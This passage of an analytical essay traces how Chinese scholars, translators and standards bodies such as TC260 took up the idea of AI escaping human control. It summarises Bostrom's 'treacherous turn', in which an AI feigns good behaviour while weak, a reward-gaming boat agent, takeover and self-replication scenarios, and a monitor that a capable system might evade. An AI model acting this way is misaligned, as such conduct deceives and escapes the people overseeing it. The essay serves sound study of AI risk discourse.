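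Liu argues that two other defences fail because people lack foresight. He builds on the Collingridge dilemma, a standard idea in technology policy, which holds that nobody can predict a technology's effects while it is young, and that by the time the effects are clear it is too entrenched to change. He adds that nobody would agree to a research ban broad enough to work, though people might agree to a narrower, ineffective one. He also describes "concealment by higher ability" (能力高位蒙蔽), in which less capable people cannot detect the dangers that more capable people create, as when drug testers in sport lag behind the chemists. Liu was writing about people and institutions, but AI safety researchers raise the same difficulty when they ask how humans could supervise a system cleverer than themselves.

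Liu worries most about error correction failing as a defence. He sums up the problem in four named dilemmas: people keep making large mistakes (the prisoner), cannot stop to make repairs (the high-speed train), cannot offset the harm afterwards (the double-edged sword), and are putting ever more power within reach of anyone tempted to use it (the magic ring).

Liu's argument about competition is serious, but he has made it hard to disprove, because if he attributes every year without a catastrophe to luck, no number of safe years can count against it. He also blames the Western market economy and ends by presenting China's peaceful rise as a source of hope, although nothing in his four premises is specific to the West. Scientific priority and military rivalry also drive Chinese laboratories.

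### Where AI enters the argument

Liu says little about AI in the 2020 paper and takes most of his detailed cases from nuclear physics and biology. He lists AI with synthetic biology and gene editing as fast-moving fields that alarm people. He mentions strong AI once, in his proposal for "hard ethics" (硬伦理), a set of compulsory global rules. Anyone researching strong AI would need a licence from a national or international authority and would lose it for breaking the rules. Every publication in a high-risk field would carry a traceable code, and AI systems would help to find and delete publications without one.

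In two places Liu goes further and lists robots alongside extremists among those who might use frontier technology to do harm. This treats a machine as an agent with its own intentions, but he does not explain how it would develop them.

Liu apparently said more about AI in his earlier work. Wang Yanyu (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Research*, credits Liu's 2002 article with the claims that AI could threaten human safety before it surpassed human intelligence in all areas, and that AI could itself produce ruinous knowledge. The second claim fits Liu's scheme, since a machine that makes discoveries would speed up a process that nobody can steer, even if the machine were neither conscious nor disobedient.

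Liu arrived at the idea of loss of control from the history of the atomic bomb and of biotechnology, and applied it to AI afterwards. If his date is right, his concept of ruinous knowledge is three years older than the 2002 paper in which Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, set out the idea of existential risk. By 2020 Liu knew Bostrom's work and admired his classification of such risks, but criticised a 2017 report by Bostrom's team for neglecting the flaws in Western development and the holes in existing defences. Liu's references do not include older warnings about machines, such as those of the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960 and the novelist Vernor Vinge in 1993. He may have read them, but his argument does not depend on them. He drew a good deal on other foreign thought, including Robert Oppenheimer's remarks on discovery and the sociologist Ulrich Beck's theory of the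 "risk society".

### Wang Yanyu's five kinds of lost control

Wang, who works at the same institute as Liu, made AI the main subject. His paper, published in August 2020 in the same journal issue as Liu's, includes a category called AI失控风险, "AI loss-of-control risk". He separates this from AI failure (失效), in which a system does its set job badly, as when a Tesla did not recognise a white trailer in strong light. He defines an AI system as out of control when it can learn and evolve to some degree and, without effective supervision, departs from its original goal and behaves in unexpected ways. He distinguishes five kinds.

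| Cause of lost control | Wang's example |
|---|---|
| Immature system | An industrial robot crushed a 22-year-old technician in Germany in 2015 |
| Learned behaviour | An OpenAI agent in a boat-racing game circled endlessly to collect points, catching fire and hitting other boats |
| Human design | Gordon Briggs programmed robots in 2015 to refuse orders that threatened their own safety |
| Contest between human and machine | An automatic system on a Boeing 737 MAX 8 overrode its pilots, and the aircraft crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 |
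| Improper use | One trader's high-frequency program set off mass selling by others in the American "flash crash" of May 2010 |

Only the boat clearly fits Wang's definition. The Boeing system followed fixed rules and did not learn, and Briggs's robots did what Briggs had programmed them to do. Still, the Boeing case is a good example of people being unable to stop a system in time, which is the other half of what loss of control usually means. Wang grouped very different kinds of accidents under 失控, which is broad enough in ordinary Chinese to cover them all. This let readers see loss of control as something that had already happened, but a factory accident and a misdirected learning system need quite different remedies.

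Wang divides future strong AI into two kinds. "Strong AI 1" would become conscious and try to control humanity. He dismisses this idea as more philosophical than scientific, citing the neuroscientist Poo Mu-ming on how little brain science can explain about consciousness. This is a weak reason, because engineers have often built things before anyone understood how they worked. "Strong AI 2" does not need consciousness. Its defining feature is "autonomous goal generation" (自主目标生成能力), meaning it can adjust its goals or form new ones, and act on them. Wang thinks systems with these features will probably appear, given enough time.

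In the Chinese debate, many people rejected "strong AI" because they took it to imply a conscious mind. Wang could agree with them about consciousness and still treat escape from control as a practical problem.

Wang describes the essence of strong AI as 异化 ("alienation"), meaning that its goals and behaviour break out of the original design. The State Council's 2017 plan had used the same word in 机器人异化 ("robot alienation") without defining it. Wang's usage shows that a Chinese scholar could use 异化 for something very close to loss of control, but it doesn't prove that the word had this meaning in the plan three years earlier.

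Wang then lists seven routes to strong AI 2:

1. People release machines that make all their own decisions. His example is a South Korean gun turret that could in principle operate without human intervention.
2. AI systems learn from one another, as in Toyota's "fleet learning", where one robot shares its experience with all the rest.
3. Devices learn directly from their users, without passing through a central system.
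4. A system repeatedly improves its own code. Wang cites Google's AutoML of 2017 and describes it as inventing AI systems entirely outside human control, which is an exaggeration, since people still set its task.
5. Behaviour mutates, through outside interference or through a system's own trial and error. The example is a Promobot robot that twice tried to leave its laboratory in 2016, a story that was also good publicity for the robot's maker.
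6. A "seed AI" forms its own goals without outside input. Wang points to a robot at Columbia University that built a model of itself.
7. Engineers use biological material, such as implanted memories or laboratory-grown brain tissue.

The first route on the list gives a machine more authority, and the second and third give it more knowledge, but none of them by itself gives it a new goal. A deeper problem is that Wang, by making new goals the mark of dangerous AI, left out the possibility that a far more capable system might do great damage while pursuing exactly the goal it was given. The agent steering the boat, for example, never acquired a new goal. It pursued the score its designers had given it, which was a poor measure of what they wanted.

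### A paper with two sets of ancestors

Wang drew much of this from the works he cites. He opens with a quotation from Allan Dafoe's research agenda on AI governance, written at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and cites Wiener, Vinge, Bostrom and the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He also recounts the four stages of a takeover by a superintelligence from Bostrom's book, which was already available in Chinese. He uses "seed AI", Yudkowsky's term for a system designed to improve itself, but gives it a different meaning, since he lists self-improvement as a separate route.

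Wang's discussion of governance draws largely on Liu, including for the failure of ethical rules and the four dilemmas. Wang illustrates Liu's claims with AI cases. In July 2018 about 2,400 researchers signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, and two months later Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia opposed formal negotiations on a ban. Google's staff forced the company to announce its withdrawal from a Pentagon project, but Amazon and Microsoft kept seeking military work. Wang wants red lines for research, with penalties for crossing them, and a new discipline of "machine risk studies" (机器风险学) separate from AI ethics.

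Wang took his ideas about how AI might escape control mostly from foreign sources, and his explanation of why nobody would stop it mostly from a colleague. His paper is good evidence that foreign writing on AI risk had reached Chinese scholars by 2020, and it also shows that they already had work of their own to build on.

### Should anyone build strong AI?

Chinese computer scientists had argued about AI escaping control in the China Computer Federation's professional magazine, sometimes in response to popular writing from abroad. In a June 2015 column, *Singularity Theory*, William Wang (王威廉), then at Carnegie Mellon University, responded to an American blog post about superintelligence. The post had spread on WeChat within weeks of its publication. Wang complained that its charts had no sources and asked whether the "singularity", the moment when machines overtake humans, was science or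 junk.

In 2018 Zhou Zhihua, a leading machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, argued in the magazine that strong AI should not be pursued, and Huang Tiejun of Peking University replied. Zhou's position depends on separating strong AI, which he associates with science-fiction films, from the other kind of AI research. He also draws this distinction in a profile published by Nanjing University. If the two really are separate, researchers can leave strong AI alone and carry on with nearly everything else they do.

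Huang had already set out the opposing case in 2015, in an article that Logogram summarises. He saw no fundamental barrier to a "superbrain" that would match or surpass the human brain, because engineers could approximate the brain physically or in simulation. He thought machines would also have faster hardware, never need to rest, cooperate on any scale and be able to improve themselves. Huang expected to know by 2025 whether machines could surpass people. He hoped a superbrain would be less narrow-minded than humanity, but admitted it remained to be seen whether people would meet "angels or devils".

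Huang's argument that strong AI is possible does not answer Zhou's conclusion that no one should build it. It could even strengthen Zhou's case, since there is little point in renouncing something impossible. To refute Zhou's conclusion, Huang needed a reason to expect the superbrain to be benign, but in 2015 he only hoped it would be.

Zhou's conclusion has two weaknesses of its own. First, it depends on a distinction between strong AI and ordinary machine learning. The large language models of the following years came out of ordinary machine learning, and they took on an ever wider range of tasks without anyone first copying a brain or creating a conscious mind. A researcher who resolved in 2018 to avoid strong AI could have helped build them with a clear conscience. Second, it relies on voluntary restraint, which Liu thought hopeless because it fails if even one laboratory ignores it.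 Zhou's position gives an individual scientist a reason to abstain, but stopping everyone else would take something like Liu's licences.

Huang remained interested in the dangers, and in 2021 he was a co-author, with Gao Wen, of a paper on technical defences against the risks of AGI. The two questions in the dispute, whether strong AI can be built and whether it should be, later became the title of a Chinese survey by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*. The centre collected 1,032 valid questionnaires, and the China Computer Federation and other bodies invited 63 experts to take part. The survey came out in March 2023, just over three months after ChatGPT, so the answers are an uncertain guide to what people thought in 2018.

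### Philosophers, lawyers and the "false problem"

The ChinAI newsletter's *The Bostrom of China* introduces an essay by Zhao Tingyang, an influential political philosopher who regarded superintelligence as an existential risk and proposed minimum conditions for safety. The newsletter, not Zhao, made the comparison with Bostrom. In the shorter term, Zhao worried about unemployment, AI weapons, people's alienation from one another, and a paradox about self-driving cars. In discussing unemployment, he argued that Marx had failed to predict high technology, which suggests that he drew on more than the English-language debate.

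Other scholars denied that AI posed a special problem of control. A 2016 essay on the People's Tribune website, *How Will "Strong AI" Change the World?*, argued that under existing conditions man-made machines would go out of control only in the sense that aeroplanes, dams or nuclear plants do. Yuan Wei's *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* (2021) drew on historical materialism to argue that the risks of AI come from its use, which depends on a society's mode of production. On this view, the concern should be who owns the machines. Scholars could therefore use Marxist vocabulary to turn attention away from loss of control as easily as to raise the issue.

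The public argument also appeared in the Chinese press. On 18 July 2017, two days before the State Council released its AI plan, the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily printed a debate between humanities scholars and natural scientists on whether AI needed an ethical "brake". One participant, Yu Hai, began with the program AlphaGo's defeat of the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie that May. He compared the blow to human dignity with those dealt by Copernicus, Marx and Freud, but added that AI could still do rather little. The next year, the computer scientist Tan Tieniu described the quarrel between an "angel camp" and a "devil camp" to senior legislators, in a lecture translated as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018).

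Legal scholars produced the most, or at least the most conspicuous, writing about autonomous machines. They asked whether an AI that commits a crime outside its programmed limits could be criminally responsible. Ye Liangfang, in *Is AI a Proper Subject of Criminal Responsibility?*, argued that it could not, because nobody can build a machine with a human mind, and a machine without feelings cannot suffer punishment. This answer leaves open how to stop such a machine. Liu Yanhong (2019), in *A Critique of Anti-Intellectualism in AI Legal Research*, thought much of the debate worthless. She wrote that criminal-law publications on AI had increased sharply since 2017, perhaps in response to the State Council's plan, and that many of them pursued "false problems".

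### How small was the literature?

Whether this literature was small therefore depends on what one counts. Liu Yidong wrote in 2020 that Chinese scholars had produced hardly any research on major technological risk as such, apart from a few articles interpreting policy. Wang acknowledged a large body of Chinese work on AI risk, but complained that it dealt mostly with data, algorithms, information security or single fields, and confused risk with ethics. Both men wanted a new field of study, which gave them a motive to find the existing research thin. But the evidence supports them on the narrower subject of AI escaping human control. Wang had to rely on foreign authors for most of his account of future AI.

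The group around Liu was also close-knit. His paper and Wang's carry the same grant number, from their institute's project on the social risks of technology. A third author in that issue, the Beijing philosopher Liu Xiaoting, adopted the concept of ruinous knowledge in *The Nature of Risks and the Transformation of Development* (2020) and urged scholars to stop describing technology as a double-edged sword. AI was not among his four examples of humanity close to disaster, which were nuclear energy, pollution, global warming and the collapse of ecosystems.

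Sheehan dates the large change in how China's AI community discussed safety to the two years before August 2024, but a few prominent scientists changed earlier. In a speech in Wuzhen in 2022, before ChatGPT, the Tsinghua computer scientist Zhang Bo said that he and others had expected to lose control of robots only when they approached human intelligence. Instead, he said in Logogram's translation, "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about the neural networks of the day and the dangers of biased algorithms and deepfake fraud.

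## How much came through translated books and papers?

Wang Yanyu's 2020 account of future AI drew mostly on foreign authors, and by then Chinese publishers had brought out several of the main books on the subject. Translation is easy to document because every edition has a date and a publisher. Showing what a Chinese author took from a book is harder, but in a 2021 paper by Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and five colleagues, the borrowing can be traced almost line by line.

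### The Chinese editions

Between 2015 and 2023, mainland publishers issued translations of four of the best-known English-language books on the dangers of advanced AI. One was by Bostrom, and the others were by Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; and Brian Christian, an American writer.

| Original | Chinese title | Publisher and year |
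|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | 超级智能, "Superintelligence" | CITIC Press, 2015 |
| Tegmark, *Life 3.0* (2017) | 生命3.0, "Life 3.0" | Zhejiang Education Publishing House, 2018 |
| Russell, *Human Compatible* (2019) | AI新生, roughly "AI's new life" | CITIC Press, 2020 |
| Christian, *The Alignment Problem* (2020) | 人机对齐, "Human–machine alignment" | Hunan Science and Technology Press, 2023 |

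The first three reached Chinese readers about a year after the originals. The translation of Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) came out three years after the original and after ChatGPT's release, so it cannot have influenced anything Chinese officials wrote before 2023. Chinese publishers work under state licence, so the publication of these books suggests that the authorities did not regard superintelligence as a forbidden subject, though it doesn't mean that anyone in government agreed with the books.

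Taiwan has its own edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A bookseller's page for the English reprint (2016) gives the title in traditional characters as 超智慧:AI風險的最佳解答, "Superintelligence: the best answer to AI risk". Taiwanese writers use 智慧 for the "intelligence" in AI where mainland writers use 智能, so a search for 超级智能 would miss their texts.

CITIC also published a book on the technological singularity by Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics in London. In May 2016 the state newspaper China Daily interviewed Shanahan in Beijing and described the singularity as the idea that a machine with human-level intelligence could improve itself and so lead quickly to "super AI", with possible threats as well as benefits. Shanahan thought this might or might not happen. The State Council's AI plan, released more than a year later, did not mention the idea.

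Some prominent scientists recommended these books. Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, endorsed the Chinese edition of *Human Compatible*, and Zhang discussed it with Russell at a Chinese AI conference in 2021. Huang's endorsement is good evidence that he sympathized with the book, but not that he used it, and his 2021 paper on AGI doesn't cite Russell.

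Small organisations translated shorter works. Zhu Xiaohu of the Center for Safe AGI translated Bostrom and Carl Shulman's propositions on digital minds into Chinese, and Concordia AI translated pieces on alignment to publicise a series of lectures. These translations probably reached people who were already interested, since no large publisher published them.

### A call for "powerful" AI

The Future of Life Institute had posted a Chinese version of its open letter on AI research by 15 May 2017, two months before the State Council released its plan. The English letter asks for research to keep increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial". A robust system keeps working in conditions that nobody planned for. *AI Open Letter Chinese* (2017) translates "robust" as 强大, "powerful", in both the title and the closing call for research, and uses the same word for "capable" in between. A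 Chinese reader could easily have taken the letter as an appeal to make AI powerful and useful, which was more or less the State Council's programme.

One sentence, 我们的AI系统必须做我们想要它们做的事情 ("our AI systems must do what we want them to do"), was translated intact and expresses the idea of alignment without using the word.

The Future of Life Institute's Asilomar principles were also available in Chinese by June 2019, when the blogger greentfrapp, in *FLI's Asilomar AI Principles* (2019), took the four translations (Chinese, German, Japanese and Russian) as a sign that the institute wanted an international audience. Besides the errors already described, the Chinese text at Shanghai Jiao Tong University weakens the principle on superintelligence. In English, the principle is that superintelligence "should only be developed" for widely shared ideals and for all humanity. The translator left out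 "should" and "only", which turned a restriction on building superintelligence into a description of its purpose: 超级智能的开发是为了服务广泛认可的伦理观念, "the development of superintelligence is to serve widely recognised ethical ideas".

### Bostrom in an engineering journal

The most detailed evidence of borrowing is *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), which the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal received on 7 April 2021 and put online on 1 June. All seven authors worked at Peking University. (The first, Liu Yuqing, is not the historian Liu Yidong.)

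The Academy funded the work through a consulting project on the 安全 ("safe" or "secure") and 自主可控 ("indigenous and controllable") development of new-generation AI, and the journal published the paper under the same heading. The paper's discussion of AI that might turn against its developers therefore appeared under a slogan from industrial policy.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues identify three sources of risk. The first is models that nobody can interpret. If a brain-like machine diagnoses a patient, doctors can estimate its accuracy from statistics, but they can't see which facts about the patient led to the diagnosis, or whether something interfered with it. The second is unreliable algorithms and hardware. Their examples are a European rocket lost because a number was too long for the hardware, the flash crash on Wall Street, and hacking. The third is uncontrollable autonomous consciousness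 (自主意识的不可控性). People can control the first version of a self-developing system, but the system may then write its own rules of evolution and improve itself repeatedly until it is far beyond human understanding.

Logogram matches these three to an earlier Western division of AI safety into assurance, robustness and specification. The first two pairs fit well, but the third does not, because specification is about people giving a system the wrong goal, whereas the Peking University authors fear a system that develops beyond what people gave it. They also don't cite the Western scheme, so the match is weak evidence of borrowing.

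The paper then proposes to assess AGI by its ability, motivation and behaviour. Despite the name "assessment system" (评估体系), it gives no scale, test or threshold for any of the three. Each heading introduces a reason why assessment will be difficult, and most of those reasons come from Bostrom or Tegmark.

| Part of the 2021 paper | Where it comes from | What the authors changed |
|---|---|---|
| The "treacherous turn" (背叛转折) | Bostrom, cited | Made it depend on consciousness |
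| Supervising AGI as a principal–agent problem (委托–代理) | Bostrom, not cited at this point | Little |
| Four methods of motivation selection | Bostrom, cited | Shortened them |
| Loading human values into AI | Bostrom, not cited at this point | Thought evolution more promising than he did |
| Conditions for whole-brain emulation (全脑仿真) | Bostrom, cited | Little |
| Disaster as the default result of an intelligence explosion | Bostrom, not cited at this point | Made it certain |
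| Machine ability as rising water | Hans Moravec, through Tegmark, cited | Little |

They cite Bostrom's book five times, more than any other work.

### What the authors changed

Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is a prediction about strategy: a weak AI has reason to cooperate whatever its goals are, because people could switch it off, and it loses that reason once it is strong enough to resist. Good behaviour during testing is therefore poor evidence of good aims. Liu and colleagues write that people need not worry about harm while AI is weak and they can control it, but that once it exceeds them in every respect and is conscious as they are, it becomes hard to judge whether it will keep obeying. Their version leaves out the AI's pretence of good aims and adds consciousness. On Bostrom's account, people should worry while AI is still weak, because a system with bad aims would be hiding them.

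The Chinese paper restores the missing part a paragraph later, when it compares people supervising AGI to a principal who relies on an agent and concludes that AGI's behaviour in early tests can't show whether it will be reliable later. Bostrom reached the same conclusion from the treacherous turn. But the paper leaves out deception, so its readers have little idea why the tests would be uninformative.

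The section on motivation selection, meaning ways to give a system harmless aims in the first place, is much closer to the original. It covers four methods:

- Direct specification (直接规定) means writing down rules or goals. The authors repeat Bostrom's complaints that Asimov's first law leaves "harm" and "human" undefined, and that a machine told to keep people smiling might just stimulate their muscles.
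- Domesticity (驯化) means giving the system modest ambitions, so that it limits itself.
- Augmentation (扩增) starts from an agent whose motives are already good and makes it cleverer. The motives may not survive the change.
- Indirect normativity (间接规范) sets out a procedure by which the AI works out its own standards.

The paper then discusses value loading without choosing among the four. Nobody can list the right action for every situation, so the system has to be given values in a more general form, such as a formula or rule. The paper suggests evolutionary algorithms, which generate candidate rules at random and keep those that score well, or reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much reward as possible.

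Logogram found this passage incoherent because it first calls evolutionary algorithms a feasible route, then appears to say that the same thing would be extremely difficult and possible only by emulating a whole brain. Bostrom's chapter on acquiring values clears up most of the confusion. He treats evolution, reinforcement learning and the way humans pick up values as separate methods, and he thinks the human way may work only in an emulated brain. The Peking University passage seems to reverse itself because it covers all three in two short paragraphs.

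The passage's more serious fault is that it presents evolution and reinforcement learning as possible solutions but leaves out Bostrom's objections to both. He thought evolution was unpromising because a search can find a design that passes the formal test but isn't what anyone intended. He also argued that a reinforcement learner never acquires new final values, since it only gets better at estimating what will bring reward.

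They are gloomier than Bostrom about the outcome. He asks in a chapter title whether the default outcome is doom. They conclude that if AI reaches a certain level and an intelligence explosion (runaway self-improvement) follows, "the default consequence is necessarily certain disaster" (默认后果必然是造成确定性灾难). Without citing anyone, they say people should design a controlled explosion by setting the necessary initial conditions. The publisher's summary of *Superintelligence* includes both ideas, "engineer initial conditions" and "controlled detonation".

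The image of rising water comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pictured human abilities as a landscape in which height stands for difficulty to a computer and a rising sea covers whatever computers can already do. The paper cites Tegmark's *Life 3.0* for this image and also adopts Tegmark's critical sea level, the point at which machines can design AI themselves.

The Peking University authors give one sentence to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an American paper on practical failures such as a cleaning robot that breaks a vase, which they cite as a precedent. They credit it to OpenAI, though most of its authors worked at Google or at universities. They add that the American government then set up a 人工智能安全委员会, "AI safety/security commission". This was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which dealt largely with military and economic competition, much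 of it with China. Because the Chinese name leaves out "national", a Chinese reader would naturally take it for a body concerned with keeping AI safe.

### Three ideas without their usual names

Liu and colleagues discuss superintelligence, loss of control and alignment without using the terms 超级智能, 失控 or 对齐. For superintelligence they write 超级AI, "super AI", although 超级智能 is on the cover of the mainland edition of Bostrom's book. For loss of control they use 不可控性, "uncontrollability", and for alignment 赋予人类价值观, "endowing with human values". Anyone searching for the standard terms would therefore miss one of the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of all three ideas.

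The paper cites Bostrom and Tegmark in English, so it may not have drawn on the Chinese editions. The best clue is its translation of "domesticity" as 驯化, which ordinarily means taming an animal. Two people translating the word separately would probably not both choose 驯化. If the CITIC edition also uses it, that would be good evidence that the paper drew on that edition. Either way, the paper is firm evidence that foreign books influenced Chinese scientists, but much weaker evidence that translations did.

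Some of the paper is plainly its authors' own work. It predicts that researchers will analyse animal and human brains in much finer detail within about 20 years, and will build "brain-like machines" (类脑机) on which AGI could run. This was Huang's research programme, and four of the 23 references are to works he wrote or co-wrote. The stress on consciousness fits that programme too, since someone who hopes to reach AGI by copying the brain will naturally ask whether the copy is conscious. As Logogram points out, the paper confusingly treats consciousness both as a goal, in a passage on learning how to learn, and as what makes AGI dangerous. Wang had avoided this problem a year earlier by defining dangerous AI without reference to consciousness.

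Their most concrete proposal comes from computer security. They would split a system into a network that holds values and a network that acts, and put explicit rules on each action because nobody can inspect the values directly. "Trusted computing" (可信计算), which they compare to a computer's immune system, would then monitor the sequence of actions and interrupt any that went against human values. It would need to follow the sequence because a harmful plan can consist of steps that are each harmless. But the monitor would need its own definition of acceptable behaviour, and a system far cleverer than its designers might find ways around the monitor.

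Other parts of the paper have little to do with escape from control. It proposes standardising common components of neural networks, largely so that chips can run them faster. It also calls for international cooperation and more trained specialists, especially home-grown ones. It acknowledges that China lags behind on AGI safety because its researchers and companies concentrate on developing AI.

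### Essays that arrive overnight

Since 2024, Chinese readers have no longer had to wait for a publisher to learn what Western texts on superintelligence say. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined 61 mainland sources on four American texts that predict superintelligence within a few years. The most widely covered were *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic and first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. More than 20 Chinese articles covered each, and total readership probably exceeded a million. A popular WeChat account published a summary of Amodei's essay the day after it came out.

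AI Frontiers describes the coverage as serious and sympathetic, but it counts 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position. An editor may summarise a warning of catastrophe only because they expect people to click on it.

Chinese editors also filtered the texts. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four texts. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's version replaced the Party with "large state entities". AI Frontiers attributes this mostly to contributors' and editors' choices, since the originals were freely available in China. Readers of such versions saw the argument that AI might escape human control, but much less of the argument about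 what their own government might do with AI.

By June 2026, Chinese readers could also find these ideas in a book by a Chinese author. According to Fudan University, Yang Qingfeng argues in *Artificial Superintelligence: Risks and Responses* that the greatest danger is a machine's "autonomous logic" rather than malice, and that even an AI with the right values could do immense damage by carrying out human goals without limit. Bostrom made much the same argument in 2014.

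### How far did the books travel into government?

The 2021 paper had an unusually close connection to officials, because the Academy of Engineering advises the government, partly through consulting projects. But the paper can't have been a source for Gao's Politburo lecture, which he gave two and a half years earlier, in October 2018. He may already have read Bostrom or Tegmark by then, though nothing in Xi's published remarks on risk at that session must have come from either of them.

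No Chinese state plan, TC260 standard or diplomatic text is known to cite any of the four translated books or the 2021 paper. Such texts seldom cite anything, so their wording is a better test of influence. The science ministry's Ethical Norms, published less than four months after the paper, do not use the terms "treacherous turn", "motivation selection" or "intelligence explosion". The norms do include a right to halt an AI system at any time, and the paper also calls for a way to interrupt one from outside, but people can arrive at that idea without reading Bostrom.

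The later essays received slightly more state-affiliated coverage. The Paper, a state media outlet, covered *AI 2027* and *The Adolescence of Technology*, and a state-backed think tank discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors argue that states may deter one another from building superintelligence. AI Frontiers found no other state-affiliated coverage. It suggests that technology commentators may influence policymakers, citing Sheehan's research into how Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers bring ideas from foreign debates into regulation. This is plausible, but the study measured readership and tone, and did not trace any of the four texts to an official document.

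## How did loss of control become a listed risk in technical standards?

The *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)*, written by a working group of China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, ranked the Asilomar principles among the world's most influential work on AI ethics. It named 13 of the 23 principles, including value alignment, human control and avoiding an arms race. These 13 make up the section that the Future of Life Institute titled "Ethics and Values". The white paper did not mention the final section, on longer-term issues, which covers superintelligence. Six years later, the same committee warned of a loss of control that could threaten human survival.

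### A danger without a name in 2019

Twenty-nine institutions, including Tsinghua University, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and IBM's Chinese subsidiary, compiled the white paper. It is dated October 2019. A state standards institute put it online on 1 November, but SESEC (2020), a European project that follows Chinese standards, dates the official release to 27 December.

Most of the risks in the document would be familiar to a cybersecurity specialist. Attackers can alter a road sign so that a car misreads it, slip bad examples into training data, or copy a company's model by sending it large numbers of queries. The working group also listed biased algorithms, leaks of personal data, flaws in open-source software and criminals' use of AI for fraud. The document had no separate class for AI that escapes its operators' control.

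"Controllability" is one of the white paper's eight attributes of AI security. The working group defined it as the ability to control AI assets so that nobody abuses AI, whether on purpose or by accident. Under this definition, the controller is whoever owns or runs the system, and the danger comes from people. The working group may have thought controllability less important than the other attributes. It ended the chapter on risk with a formal definition of AI security modelled on the Cybersecurity Law. In CSET's translation, that definition includes the other seven attributes but not controllability.

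In 2019 the working group listed something close to loss of control among infrastructure risks, alongside bugs in software frameworks, but did not name it. One entry concerns complex environments, where a system can get into more situations than anyone could test. Another concerns systems that keep learning after deployment, whose behaviour may become hard to predict. In 2020 Wang Yanyu described much the same thing as 失控 ("loss of control"). For its first standards on AI products, the working group suggested smart door locks, smart speakers and automated customer service.

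### An ethical risk in 2021

On 5 January 2021, nine months before the science ministry's committee published its Ethical Norms, TC260 issued a guide to preventing the ethical 安全 risks of AI (人工智能伦理安全风险防范指引). It addressed everyone who researches, designs, makes or deploys AI. The guide sorts ethical risks into five classes, including 失控性风险, "loss-of-control risk". The document is a "practice guide", which ranks below a national standard. TC260's secretariat issues these technical documents to publicise standards and give advice.

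The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), a think tank under the industry ministry, used the same five classes in *Research on AI Ethical Risks and Governance* (2025):

- Infringement (侵权性风险) is the direct violation of a person's rights, such as privacy, health or intellectual property.
- Discrimination (歧视性风险) is an unjust judgement or decision about a particular group.
- Social risk (社会性风险) is harm to public order from misuse, abuse or the limits of the technology.
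- Responsibility risk (责任性风险) is the difficulty of deciding who must answer for harm.
- Loss-of-control risk (失控性风险) arises when AI's behaviour and effects go 超出人类预设、理解和可控范围, "beyond what humans have preset, understand and can control".

The 2021 guide's definition of the last class is close to CCID's, but it refers to the researchers, manufacturers and deployers of AI where CCID refers to "humans". In 2021, then, loss of control meant that a company no longer understood or governed its own product. The definition does not require the product to have aims of its own, so a lending system that turned down applicants for reasons its designers could not work out might qualify.

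CCID broadened the category further by dividing loss of control into two kinds. In the first, people lose the ability to control AI. In the second, their own abilities and independence of mind decline through "cognitive offloading" (认知卸载) and "algorithm superstition" (算法迷信). Someone who stops checking a system's answers has lost control in this second sense, even if the system has done nothing unusual. CCID also asked more than ten Chinese companies, including Huawei and Tencent, what they wanted from AI ethics policy. Their common requests for supervision suited to each use, clearer rules and better coordination between rules had little to do with loss of control.

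Foreign observers could easily miss the new class because SESEC's English summary lists only risks to social values, individual rights, fairness and responsibility, which correspond to the other four classes.

TC260's source for the term is uncertain. Wang's paper on AI失控风险 came out five months before the guide, so TC260 could have borrowed the term from it. But 失控 is an everyday word, and the two definitions differ. Wang's requires that systems learn and then depart from their original goal, while the guide's requires only that they exceed their makers' plans and understanding.

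### Framework 1.0: AI as a rival

In its technical document of February 2024, TC260 advised companies to watch for long-term risks such as deception and self-replication. On 9 September 2024, it published the AI Safety Governance Framework in Chinese and English at a forum run by the internet regulator, the CAC, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. The introduction to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) presents the framework as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and to build consensus among governments, international organisations, companies and researchers. TC260 was therefore writing for foreign readers as well as Chinese companies.

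The Framework describes a much more dramatic loss of control than the 2021 guide, which described a product its makers don't understand. In the Framework, AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek outside power and try to take control from humans. The list resembles the "red lines" that Chinese and foreign scientists had drawn up in Beijing that March. TC260 divided the risks of using AI into four domains: cyberspace, the physical world, human thinking and ethics. It put loss of control under ethics, as the 2021 guide had, and listed it near discrimination and the disruption of the social order.

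Most of that content is typical of the English-language debate. Writers on AI risk had argued for years that a capable system would gather resources and power because these help with almost any goal, and that it might copy itself to avoid being switched off. Their argument does not depend on the system being self-aware. In Chinese writing on "strong AI", however, consciousness had been central, and the 2021 paper from Peking University made it the source of the danger. Most likely, someone took a foreign list of dangerous behaviours and added self-awareness, which Chinese readers would expect to find there.

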